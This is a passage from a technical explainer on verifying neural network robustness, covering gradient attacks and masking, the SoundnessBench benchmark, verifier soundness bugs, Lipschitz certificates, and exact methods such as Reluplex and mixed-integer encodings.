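When m is large, the denominator is enormous. Multiplying both scores of the running example by 200 changes no prediction, but it raises the margin at x = 0.1 from 0.9 to 180. The slope of the loss is then about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁶, which is smaller than any positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, so the computer rounds it to zero. PGD started at x = 0.1 would find a counterexample using the original scores, but not using the scaled ones. An attack on the scaled margin would still find one, because the margin's slope is −600.

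Neither kind of masking depends on ReLU. Both have repeatedly misled people who judged a defence by the attacks it survived. Tjeng and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner broke multiple defences in 2017 with loss functions designed for each one, and that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke more in 2018 by getting around what they called obfuscated gradients.

Attacks have improved since. AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) needs no hand-tuned settings and combines several attack strategies, so a defence that blocks one may still fail against another. Researchers also use more restarts. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran PGD from 1,000 random starts for 5,000 steps each, or up to five million gradient computations per input, and then ran AutoAttack.

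### Attacks compared with exact answers

Exact solvers can find adversarial examples that an attack missed. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) examines one MNIST test image, a handwritten eight, on a network trained to be robust. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, the network still classified the worst image that PGD found as an eight. A mixed-integer solver, which accounts for every combination of neurons on and off, found an image within the same limits that the network classified as a two. The paper also plots the loss on a plane through the original image and the two altered ones, where the misclassified images occupy only a corner of the perturbation set.

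Tjeng and colleagues compared their solver with gradient-based attacks on whole test sets. At ε = 0.4, PGD missed counterexamples for almost one image in ten. At the more usual ε = 0.1, they found that exactly 4.38% of the test images had a counterexample on another MNIST network, the first exact figure of this kind. They tested several architectures and robust training methods on MNIST and on the colour images of CIFAR-10, and in every case their solver found more counterexamples than a strong gradient-based attack.

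PGD does much better on many of the benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal tool that runs PGD and then, if PGD fails, makes a quick attempt at a proof. All the counterexamples it reports therefore come from PGD. Ladner and colleagues list results for SuperSimple on eight benchmarks that contain at least one counterexample and on which the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled every instance. (An instance is one network with one property to check.)

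| Benchmark | Instances with a counterexample | Found by SuperSimple's PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 47 | 38 |
| SAT ReLU (encoded logic formulas) | 50 | 34 |
| Six others combined | 730 | 730 |

Of the 730, 662 come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers, safeNLP, so the total is a poor measure of variety. The misses on SAT ReLU may also be partly due to SuperSimple's settings. The competition marked 14 of SuperSimple's other answers on that benchmark as incorrect, and n2v, another tool that searches with PGD, found all 50 counterexamples.

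The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs and 300 neurons, yet PGD missed about one counterexample in five. A tool called SobolBox found 42 of the 47 counterexamples by treating the network as a black box, sampling evenly spread inputs and refining the most promising ones. On safeNLP, which has 30 inputs, SobolBox found 203 of the 662 counterexamples and PGD found them all. Sampling covers the input space less well as the number of inputs grows, though the 20-second time limit may also have reduced the number SobolBox found.

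PGD probably looks worse in the comparisons on robust image classifiers because training has already removed the counterexamples that are easy to find. When PGD generates the training examples, the network learns to resist this attack in particular.

### Counterexamples hidden on purpose

Failed attacks also make it hard to check a verifier. If nobody can find a counterexample to a reported proof, the proof may be valid or the verifier may have a bug. Zhou and colleagues describe a case from the 2023 competition, where the team behind the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers (image classifiers built from the architecture used in language models). The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

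The designers of that benchmark had removed the instances for which PGD found a counterexample. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 remaining instances, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the competition counted them as correct because no tool produced a counterexample.

SoundnessBench avoids this problem by using networks with known counterexamples. For each network, Zhou and colleagues drew 20 random inputs with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates, randomly assigned each input one of two labels, and surrounded it with a box of radius 0.2 or 0.5 that didn't overlap the others. In ten of the boxes, they chose a point for the network to misclassify by shifting every coordinate of the input up or down at random by 98% to 100% of the radius. Each chosen point is therefore close to a corner of its box, and a box with 25 coordinates has over 33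 million corners.

They then trained the network on the sum of two losses. One loss raises the score of the wrong class at the planted points only until it leads by 0.01, because a bigger lead made the counterexamples easier for attacks to find. The other loss trains the network to correctly classify the points that PGD finds in all 20 boxes.

These aims conflict, and training on each new set of attacks tended to undo the protection against earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on all the attack points from the latest 300 passes through the data. They tested both techniques on four convolutional networks, training each with five random seeds. The full method hid an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten counterexamples, depending on the network. Without the cap of 0.01, the average was at most 1.2. When they kept only the newest attack points, as in ordinary adversarial training, no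 counterexample stayed hidden. SoundnessBench shows that strong attacks can miss counterexamples, but it doesn't estimate how often they do so in networks that weren't designed to hide them.

Across 26 networks they planted 260 counterexamples, and 206 survived both the five-million-step PGD attack and AutoAttack.

| Type of network | Planted | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, convolutional or fully connected | 200 | 157 |
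| Vision transformer | 20 | 20 |
| Tanh | 20 | 18 |
| Sigmoid | 20 | 11 |

Following the gradient missed 29 of the 40 counterexamples in the tanh and sigmoid networks, even though these networks have no kinks. The table includes only two networks of each smooth type, which is too few to rank the activation functions. Following the gradient missed all ten counterexamples in one sigmoid network and one in the other.

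Zhou and colleagues also measured how far the planted points lie from the nearest correctly classified input. For one convolutional network with a box of radius 0.5, the average distance was 0.00026 in the coordinate that changes most. An attack could come very close to a planted point and still test only correctly classified inputs.

### Verifiers that proved false properties

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the 206 instances with hidden counterexamples, using two versions of Marabou and two settings each for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Because every instance had a counterexample, any reported proof of robustness had to be wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they give for each network.

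| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh, vision transformer |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 | none |

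PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not process vision transformers, so they faced 20 fewer instances.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. Average pooling slides a window across an image and replaces the numbers inside it with their mean. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library returned invalid bounds without any warning. Its developers used the SoundnessBench instances to fix the fault. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their tool works with the commercial solver Gurobi, but nobody has confirmed the cause.

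Kinks did not cause the pooling fault, because average pooling is linear. No verifier reported a false proof on the 137 instances that used ReLU networks without pooling or transformer layers.

Passing SoundnessBench is weaker evidence that a verifier is sound than a false proof is that it is unsound. Zhou and colleagues found this when they deliberately put bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In one test, the verifiers skipped a random share of the cases they were supposed to check. On the four networks tested, the first false proof appeared only when that share reached 38% to 45%, so a verifier that skipped a third of its cases would have passed.

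The 2026 competition used a new version of SoundnessBench with two ReLU networks and 60 instances. SuperSimple's PGD found no counterexamples, as the designers intended. α,β-CROWN found 45, Vibecheck 39, n2v 14, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. Tools that combine an attack with other kinds of search can therefore find counterexamples that a plain attack misses. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, so its result needs some caution. Ladner and colleagues also record eight incorrect answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN. An incorrect answer can be a false proof or an invalid counterexample.

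### After a failed attack

SoundnessBench also has 260 ordinary instances, in which nobody planted a counterexample and no attack found one. The verifiers proved only some of these robust, and on the networks with three convolutional layers, no verifier proved more than 20%. For the instances that remain open, restarting the attack more times could lower the upper bound on the minimum margin, perhaps to zero, but could never prove robustness.

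Attacks are still the least computationally intensive way to refute a property. Each step of PGD requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, and a single counterexample disproves the property. Trying to prove a false property wastes time unless the search happens to find a counterexample. Many verifiers therefore attack first and start the slower search for a proof only if the attack fails.

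When time is limited, chance can affect a complete verifier's answer. Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with five random seeds on instances with hidden counterexamples, using a network with average pooling. It refuted between 55.6% and 66.7% of them, depending on the seed. They attribute this variation to the random starting points of its PGD attack.

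## Can the size of the gradient prove robustness?

A limit on the gradient's size throughout the perturbation set can prove robustness, which the gradient at a single input cannot do. If the margin is 6 at some input and cannot fall by more than 2 per unit of distance, every input less than 3 units away has a positive margin.

### The Lipschitz certificate

The limit on the rate of change is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of change in the margin to change in the input over a region. For any perturbation δ that stays in the region,

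m(x₀ + δ) ≥ m(x₀) − L‖δ‖

so the prediction survives every perturbation smaller than m(x₀)/L. If L is valid only within distance R of x₀, the guarantee stops at R. With several rival classes, each margin has its own constant, and the smallest ratio gives the safe radius.

The gradient is used to find L. By the mean value theorem, the change in a smooth margin m from x₀ to x₀ + δ equals ∇m(z)·δ for some point z on the line between them. Hölder's inequality bounds the size of this product by the size of δ times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual norm is the largest change that a step of size 1 can produce in a linear function with that gradient. L is therefore the largest dual norm of the gradient in the region. In a box, all coordinates can move at once, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A gradient of (3, −4) has a dual norm of 7 for a box and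 5 for Euclidean distance.

Hein and Andriushchenko proved this certificate for differentiable classifiers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) derived it directly from the definition of L and extended it to ReLU networks by using one-sided slopes at the kinks.

### Why the kinks can be ignored

Jordan and Dimakis prove a more general result. For any Lipschitz function, with any number of outputs, and an open convex region X such as the inside of a box,

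L = sup { ‖J‖ : J in the generalized Jacobian at some x in X }

Here ‖J‖ is the largest output change that the matrix J can produce from an input step of size 1. For a smooth function with one output, the formula reduces to the largest dual norm of the gradient.

The formula includes the kinks, but leaving them out doesn't change its value. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) gives a short argument for this. The generalized Jacobian at a kink consists of weighted averages of the nearby Jacobians, and the norm of a weighted average is never larger than the largest norm among the matrices being averaged. At x = 0 in the running example, the element with the largest absolute value is −3, which is also the slope just to the right.

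The full proof must also handle paths that run along a kink. The function ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has no gradient anywhere on the line x₁ = x₂, so one cannot add up gradients along that line to find how much the function changes. Jordan and Dimakis compare a short step from a kink with the same step from a nearby differentiable point. Because the function is continuous, the two changes are almost equal, so no slope along a kink can exceed the slopes beside it.

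Kinks make the Lipschitz constant L harder to find, although they don't weaken the certificate. The gradient is constant inside a linear region, so its size doesn't indicate which direction leads to a steeper region.

### The certificate on the running example

With c = 1.2, the margin at x = 0 is 1.2. The largest absolute slope in the box is 3, which gives a safe radius of 1.2/3 = 0.4. This radius is exact because the margin falls at that rate all the way from x = 0 to x = 0.4. Using the software's slope of 1 at x = 0 as L would give a radius of 1.2, which is too large because x = 0.4 is a counterexample.

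With c = 1.7, the certificate gives a radius of only 0.567, although the margin is positive at every real number. The slope of −3 ends at x = 0.5, but the radius is calculated as if that slope could continue. Smooth functions have the same problem. The margin 1.2 + sin(3x) never falls below 0.2, but its value at zero is 1.2 and its steepest slope is 3, so the certificate gives a radius of only 0.4.

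An overestimate of L still gives a valid but weaker guarantee. Jordan and Dimakis write each entry of the gradient as a sum over paths from that input to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are on. The example has three paths, with weights 1, −4 and 6. Adding their absolute values treats every path as on and ignores cancellation, which gives an overestimate of 11 for L. The certified radius for c = 1.7 then shrinks to 0.155.

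Knowing L also makes ordinary test inputs more informative. With c = 1.7 and L = 3, evaluating the margin at four evenly spaced inputs certifies an interval around each one:

| Input | Margin | Certified part of the box |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.7 | −1 to −0.767 |
| −1/3 | 1.367 | −0.789 to 0.122 |
| 1/3 | 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.567 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.433 to 1 |

The intervals overlap and cover the whole box, so four evaluations prove the network robust. This soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs d grows, because covering a box takes 2ᵈ boxes of half its radius.

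### Estimating the constant by sampling

The certificate's value depends on how well one can compute L. Weng and colleagues' method, CLEVER, estimates L from random samples. For each image and rival class, it draws 500 batches of 1,024 inputs from a ball around the image. It computes the margin's gradient at each input and keeps the largest dual norm from each batch.

The largest sampled value cannot exceed the true L and is often below it. In the network made of 25 copies of the running example, each coordinate contributes 1 or 3 to the dual norm, so L is 75. The norm reaches 75 only where every coordinate is above zero, which happens for about one random input in 34 million. Among 512,000 samples, the largest norm is most likely to be 71. The margin at the centre is 37.2, so using 71 as L would give a safe radius of 0.524, but the nearest counterexample is at distance 0.496, exactly the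 radius that L = 75 gives.

CLEVER tries to correct for this with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the rescaled maximum of a batch converges to a distribution as the batch grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper limit, as the gradient's norm does. CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 batch maxima, uses its upper limit as the estimate of L and divides the margin by that estimate.

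Weng and colleagues tested the fit statistically and found no significant mismatch for almost all images. But a curve can fit 500 maxima well and still give the wrong upper limit. ReLU networks also pose a theoretical problem, because their gradients take only finitely many values. If the batches are large enough, they all have the same maximum, and no reverse Weibull distribution describes that.

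A better check is to compare CLEVER's score with the distance to a known adversarial example, since the true safe radius cannot be larger than that distance. Weng and colleagues did this for three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On Inception-v3, the score exceeded the Euclidean distance to an example found by Carlini and Wagner's attack for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. They note that the excess was fairly small, but in each of these cases a known counterexample lay inside the supposedly safe region. On the other two networks this happened for at most 4% of images. It never happened when they measured distance by the largest change in any pixel, but those scores were also several times smaller than the distances the attacks found.

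### The dispute over gradient masking

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample is a network that masks its gradient by rounding its input. CLEVER almost certainly samples only zero gradients, so it treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score.

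Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp to answer the objection that CLEVER was never meant for functions with jumps, which have no Lipschitz constant. Suppose the running example, with c = 1.2, first rounds its input to the nearest multiple of 0.5, using ramps of width 10⁻⁹ in place of jumps. A few extra ReLUs can compute this. The chance that at least one of 512,000 samples lands on a ramp is about 1 in 1,000, so CLEVER would almost certainly report that the whole box is safe, although there are counterexamples at a distance of about 0.25. The true L is 1.5 billion, which gives a correct but useless certified radius of less than 10⁻⁹.

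Goodfellow adds that rounding on a computer turns every non-constant function into one with jumps, so no network run on a computer strictly meets CLEVER's assumptions. CLEVER gives no warning when rounding reduces the gradients it samples to zero, so a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate failed.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can get around a rounding layer as an attacker would, by treating it as the identity when computing the gradient. Weng and colleagues added that CLEVER computes gradients by backpropagation, so it avoids the numerical problems of estimating them from tiny changes in the input.

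The test used a 121-layer ImageNet classifier and 100 images. One version of the network reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and another compressed the image as a JPEG. For the easiest target class, the average score fell from 0.142 without either step to 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with compression, so masking did not inflate the scores.

This answers Goodfellow's objection for masking layers that the user knows about, and he had accepted that a user could remove the staircase. The estimate is still not a bound. Treating the rounding layer as the identity can also give a wrong answer for the defended network. In the running example with rounding, CLEVER would now find slopes of up to 3 and report a safe radius of about 0.4. That radius is correct for the original network, but the rounded network has a counterexample at a distance of 0.25.

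### Why no fast method can guarantee a good estimate

Jordan and Dimakis prove that approximating L is hard in the worst case if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This widely used conjecture states that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, has no algorithm much faster than exponential time. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of L within a factor of d^(1−c), for any fixed c above zero, for input changes measured in either the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change in any coordinate) or the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes).

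The proof turns a graph into a ReLU network. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, and even approximating the size of a graph's largest independent set is very hard. The network has one input per vertex, which the first layer limits to the range from −1 to 1. The second layer has one neuron per vertex, which is on only if that vertex's input is close to 1 and all its neighbours' inputs are close to −1. The neurons of two neighbouring vertices therefore can't be on together, so the neurons that are on mark an independent set.

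The output weights make each active neuron add exactly 1 to the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. In a path of three vertices, A–B–C, with inputs just inside 1, −1 and 1, the neurons for A and C are active, and their gradients are (½, −½, 0) and (0, −½, ½). These sum to (½, −1, ½), whose absolute entries add up to 2, the size of the largest independent set. L equals the size of the largest independent set for any graph, so a good approximation of L would also be a good approximation of that size.

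Jordan and Dimakis describe d both as the number of inputs and as the size of the network's full description. The construction supports the first reading. A dense graph with n vertices has on the order of n² edges, each with its own weights, so a factor close to n is only about the square root of the description's length. Either way, the theorem covers worst cases, so it does not predict how hard the problem will be for a trained network.

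### Computing the constant exactly

An exact method has to account for combinations of neurons and can take exponential time. LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, encodes both the forward and the backward pass of the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

LipMIP first bounds the input to every ReLU. It then gives each neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Linear constraints allow a = 1 only if the pre-activation is at least zero, and a = 0 only if it is at most zero, so both values are allowed at a kink. In the backward pass, each neuron multiplies the incoming gradient g by a. Linear constraints can express this product p as well, once g has known bounds. If g lies between −5 and 5, for example, the constraints are

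−5a ≤ p ≤ 5a and g − 5(1 − a) ≤ p ≤ g + 5(1 − a)

The constraints force p = g when a = 1 and p = 0 when a = 0. The solver then maximises the dual norm of the resulting gradient at the input.

In the running example, the slope is 1 − 4a₂ + 6a₃. On its own, this expression could reach 7, with a₂ = 0 and a₃ = 1. But those values require x to be both at most 0 and at least 0.5, so the constraints rule them out. The largest absolute value of the remaining slopes is 3.

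LipBaB, a method by Bhowmick and colleagues, reaches the same answer by branch and bound. It represents the slope of each unstable neuron by the interval [0, 1]. Multiplying these intervals through the network gives a range for every entry of the Jacobian, and hence an upper bound on L. LipBaB then splits the part of the input space with the highest bound into one where a chosen neuron is on and one where it is off.

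In the example, the first range for the slope is −3 to 7, so the first bound on L is 7. Splitting at x = 0 leaves a slope of exactly 1 on the left. On the right, h₂ is on, so the slope lies between −3 and 3 and the bound drops to 3. Splitting again at x = 0.5 gives slopes of exactly −3 and 3, so L = 3. LipBaB examines five sub-problems, counting the original one. Bhowmick and colleagues prove that a network with p linear regions never needs more than 2p − 1 sub-problems, and here p = 3, so the limit is five.

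The largest network used to test LipBaB had ten inputs and three hidden layers of 30 neurons. With changes measured by the largest coordinate, LipBaB's first upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was 272, after 0.2 seconds. It reached the exact value, 39.1, after 60 seconds. Stopping early still gives a valid upper bound. The software that checks whether a combination of active neurons is possible has a small numerical tolerance, so in rare cases it may accept an impossible one, which can make the reported constant too high.

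Exact values also let researchers measure the error of other methods. Jordan and Dimakis did this on boxes of radius 0.1, for networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. FastLip bounds the gradient in much the same way as LipBaB's first step.

| Method | What it returns | Average time (s) | Average error in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest random sample | lower bound | 0.33 | −42% |
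| CLEVER | estimate | 20.6 | −37% |
| LipMIP | exact value | 69.2 | 0% |
| LipMIP without whole-number constraints | upper bound | 0.23 | +39% |
| FastLip | upper bound | 0.002 | +63% |
| Product of the layers' norms | upper bound | under 0.001 | +213% |

An estimate of L that is 37% too low makes the claimed radius 59% larger than the certificate allows. Fitting a distribution reduced this error only slightly. On a second group of networks, trained on artificial data, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high, so a user cannot apply a standard correction.

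### Bounding the gradient of larger networks

Exact methods become impractical on networks of modest size. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran LipMIP on small networks with 16 inputs in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*. With 32 neurons per hidden layer, it found the exact Lipschitz constant, 12.13, in 16 seconds. With 64, it was still running after 1,000 seconds, and its best upper bound was 102.64. Multiplying the norms of the layers gave a better bound, 33.02, almost instantly.

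Chen and colleagues obtain upper bounds by describing the kinks with polynomials. The slope v of a ReLU with input z satisfies v(v − 1) = 0 and (v − ½)z ≥ 0. They relax the resulting problem to a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem with efficient solvers. For one random network with 80 inputs and a hidden layer of 80 neurons, this gave an upper bound of 2.68 in 10 seconds, and random sampling gave a lower bound of 1.86. An earlier linear programming method, which allowed v to take any value between 0 and 1, gave an upper bound of 4.68 in 71 seconds.

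Shi and colleagues scale further by adapting linear bound propagation, a technique that encloses a network's outputs between linear functions. They first use it in the usual way to bound every pre-activation. Then they apply it to the backward pass, where each unstable neuron multiplies the incoming gradient g by some number between 0 and 1, so the result lies between 0 and g. If g can have either sign, the highest possible result is max(0, g), which is ReLU(g). The backward pass therefore has kinks of its own, and the method encloses them between straight lines as it does in the forward pass.

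RecurJac, an earlier method, uses constant bounds when g can have either sign. If g lies between −1.5 and 1.5, RecurJac's upper bound is always 1.5. Shi and colleagues instead use the line 0.5g + 0.75, which is only 0.75 at g = 0, and prove that no other straight line gives a tighter bound. They can then tighten the result by splitting on neurons, as LipBaB does.

They compared these methods on two digit classifiers. The table gives average upper bounds on L for 100 test images, with the running time in seconds in brackets. LipMIP had a limit of 120 seconds, and the methods that split on neurons had about 60.

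| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the layers' norms | 3,257 (0) | 80,240 (0) |
| LipMIP | 14,219 (121) | no bound |
| LipBaB | 948 (63) | no bound |
| RecurJac | 1,091 (0.2) | 12,515 (115) |
| Shi and colleagues, without splitting | 688 (5) | 5,473 (8) |
| Shi and colleagues, with splitting | 397 (52) | 5,459 (60) |

On the convolutional network, splitting used up the remaining time but improved the bound by less than 1%. The method also worked on a six-layer network for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, taking 137 seconds per image. The method's bound was 25,096, compared with 714,189 using RecurJac's constants and 87 million from the product of norms.

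A bound can be far tighter than other bounds and still certify very little. The bound of 5,459 applies to each class score, so the margin between two scores could change at up to twice that rate. Even a margin of 10 would guarantee robustness only within a radius of less than 0.001. The true constant may be much smaller, but no exact method could compute it for this network.

Bounds on the gradient can prove more if we keep the signs of its entries. If an entry is positive throughout the box, the margin is lowest where that input is lowest. When every entry has a fixed sign, evaluating the margin at one corner of the box, determined by those signs, gives its exact minimum. In the running example, the slope is positive for every x between −1 and 0, so the minimum on that interval is the margin at −1. Shi and colleagues used signs to check a network that predicts whether a person has a high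 income. For 98 of 100 people, they proved that the predicted chance of a high income rises with hours worked per week across the dataset's range of hours.

Training can make the certificate more useful by keeping L small. Jordan and Dimakis tracked the exact constant of a small network during training and found that it grew. Of the methods they tried, training on adversarial examples limited it best. Penalising large weights led to a higher constant than no penalty, although one might expect it to reduce L. Other researchers build networks whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1. If this limit applies to every class score, the margin's constant is at most 2, so half the margin is a proven safe radius, which takes one forward pass to compute.

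## How do exact methods treat the kinks, and what does exactness cost?

A Lipschitz certificate assumes that the margin could keep falling at its steepest rate. Exact methods give sharper answers because they keep track of where each slope applies. If z is a ReLU's pre-activation and h is its output, then there are two cases:

off: h = 0 and z ≤ 0
on: h = z and z ≥ 0

At the kink, where z = 0, both cases give h = 0, so a verifier can assign the kink to either. Neither case involves a derivative, so an exact method never needs a value for ReLU′(0).

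A stable neuron has only one possible case. Once a verifier has chosen a case for every unstable neuron, the margin is affine and every condition on the input is a linear inequality. Finding the minimum margin is then a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). The network is robust if the minimum is positive for every combination of cases.

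With k unstable neurons, there are 2ᵏ possible on/off combinations. The running example has two unstable neurons, h₂ and h₃, so it has four combinations. Three of them are the linear pieces of the margin, with minima of c − 1, c − 1.5 and c − 1.5. No input produces the fourth, in which h₂ is off and h₃ is on.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that solving every combination separately works only for very small networks. Practical exact methods try to rule out many combinations at once.

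### Repairing violated ReLUs

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and a set of equations linking the variables. If a variable is outside its limits, simplex changes another variable to bring it back, rearranging the equations where necessary. It stops when every variable is within its limits, or when it finds one that no adjustment can bring back, which proves that there is no solution.

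Reluplex represents each ReLU with two variables, its input z and its output h. It first replaces the constraint h = max(0, z) with the weaker constraint that h cannot be negative. Once simplex steps have brought all variables within their limits, Reluplex picks a ReLU that violates the original constraint and changes z or h to satisfy it. If this repair pushes other variables outside their limits, the simplex steps resume. If the same ReLU keeps needing repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into one case where that ReLU is off and one where it is on. Katz and colleagues set the threshold for splitting at five repairs.

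In the running example with c = 1.2, h₁ always equals x + 1, so the task is to find an x between −1 and 1 for which

1.2 + x − 4h₂ + 6h₃ ≤ 0

One possible run starts with x, h₂ and h₃ all at zero, where the left side is 1.2.

1. Simplex raises h₂ to 0.3, which brings the left side to zero. But the input to h₂ is x = 0, so h₂ should be 0.
2. Reluplex repairs this by raising x to 0.3. To keep the left side at zero, h₂ has to rise to 0.375.
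3. Reluplex raises x to 0.375, and h₂ rises to about 0.394. Each repair shrinks the mismatch to a quarter of its previous size but never removes it.
4. After five repairs, Reluplex splits on h₂. In the off case, x is at most 0, and the margin is at least 0.2. In the on case, h₂ = x and the left side becomes 1.2 − 3x + 6h₃. Simplex raises x to 0.4, where this is zero and h₃ is correctly off.

The result, x = 0.4, is a counterexample. With c = 1.7, the margin is at least 0.7 when h₂ is off. When h₂ is on, Reluplex also has to split on h₃, and the margin is at least 0.2 on both sides. These three cases prove the network robust. Reluplex doesn't have to check the fourth case, with h₂ off and h₃ on, because turning h₂ off limits x to at most 0, which forces h₃ off.

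The same effect saves much more work in larger networks. Every split tightens the limits on other variables, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the rest. Reluplex also checks which split led to each contradiction. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, Reluplex can undo the last three without trying their alternatives.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, still splits on ReLUs in this way. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) extended it to reuse results from earlier checks. When Marabou finds that a combination such as "h₂ off, h₃ on" is impossible, it records the combination as a conflict. The conflict remains valid for any smaller perturbation set, so Marabou can skip that combination when it later checks a smaller radius. A logic solver also combines the recorded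 conflicts and may deduce that other neurons must be on or off. Reusing conflicts made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. Conflicts can't be reused for a larger radius, since the larger box may contain inputs that make the combination possible.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which are designed to advise unmanned aircraft based on inputs such as the distance to another aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Together, they take up less than 3 megabytes and were meant to replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes.

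General-purpose solvers handled the kinks poorly. With a four-hour limit on each of eight simple problems, the commercial solver Gurobi solved three within a second and ran out of time on the other five. It timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds each.

Realistic safety properties took much longer. One property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. This took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, or about 37,000 per proved network, far fewer than the up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations that 300 ReLUs allow. For another property, Reluplex took 11 hours to find an input where the network's output didn't match the table it was meant to replace.

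Reluplex took much longer when the perturbation set was larger. At one input, it proved robustness in 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01, 22 minutes for 0.05 and four hours for 0.1. A likely reason is that more neurons are unstable in a larger box.

### One binary variable for each ReLU

Instead of writing a special algorithm for ReLUs, a verifier can translate the network into a mixed-integer program and pass it to an existing solver. As in LipMIP, each unstable ReLU gets a variable a that is 0 (off) or 1 (on). If l and u are bounds on its pre-activation z, four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

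h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·a
h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0. Combined with h ≥ 0, this gives h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. When a = 1, the fourth becomes h ≤ z, so h = z, and h ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. In each case the remaining inequality has no effect, because z lies between l and u.

A solver usually starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the whole problem into one linear program. For h₂ in the running example, z = x, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper limits are

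h₂ ≤ a and h₂ ≤ x + 1 − a

Adding the inequalities eliminates a and gives h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2. Setting a = (x + 1)/2 allows every value up to this limit. At x = 0, for example, h₂ could now be 0.5, although its true value is 0. For general bounds the limit is u(z − l)/(u − l), and Tjeng and colleagues show that no tighter linear description of a single ReLU is possible from l and u alone.

With c = 1.7, this first linear program has a minimum of −0.8, at x = 0.5 with h₂ = 0.75 and a = 0.75. The true margin at that x is 0.2, so the solver has found neither a counterexample nor a proof. It therefore creates two new programs, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1. Their minima are 0.7 and 0.2, both positive, so the network is robust.

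Unlike Reluplex, the solver didn't have to split on h₃. The weight of h₃ in the margin is positive, so minimising the margin pushes h₃ down to its correct value, the larger of 0 and z₃. The weight of h₂ is −4, so minimising pushes h₂ up, and the fractional variable lets h₂ exceed its correct value. If every weight on the hidden neurons were positive or zero, the margin of a network with one hidden layer would be convex, and a single linear program would find its exact minimum however many kinks it had.

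### Why the bounds matter

Tighter values of l and u make the fractional program more accurate. Some earlier encodings used a single number M for both, setting l = −M and u = M. The pre-activation of h₃ runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so M would be 1.5. At x = 1, a fractional variable would then allow h₃ to reach 1, although its true value is 0.5. Separate bounds limit h₃ to 0.5 at that point.

Tjeng and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. Their solver averaged 3.5 seconds per image with separate bounds and about 77 minutes with a single M. Calculating the bounds also takes time, so they start with interval arithmetic, which gives loose bounds quickly. They solve a linear program for a tighter bound only if that bound could show the neuron is stable or would improve the encoding.

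The mixed-integer solver was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex at finding the nearest adversarial example to a digit. This comparison is approximate because the Reluplex times came from another paper. The next table shows how the solver performed on five digit classifiers at ε = 0.1, with a limit of 20 minutes per image.

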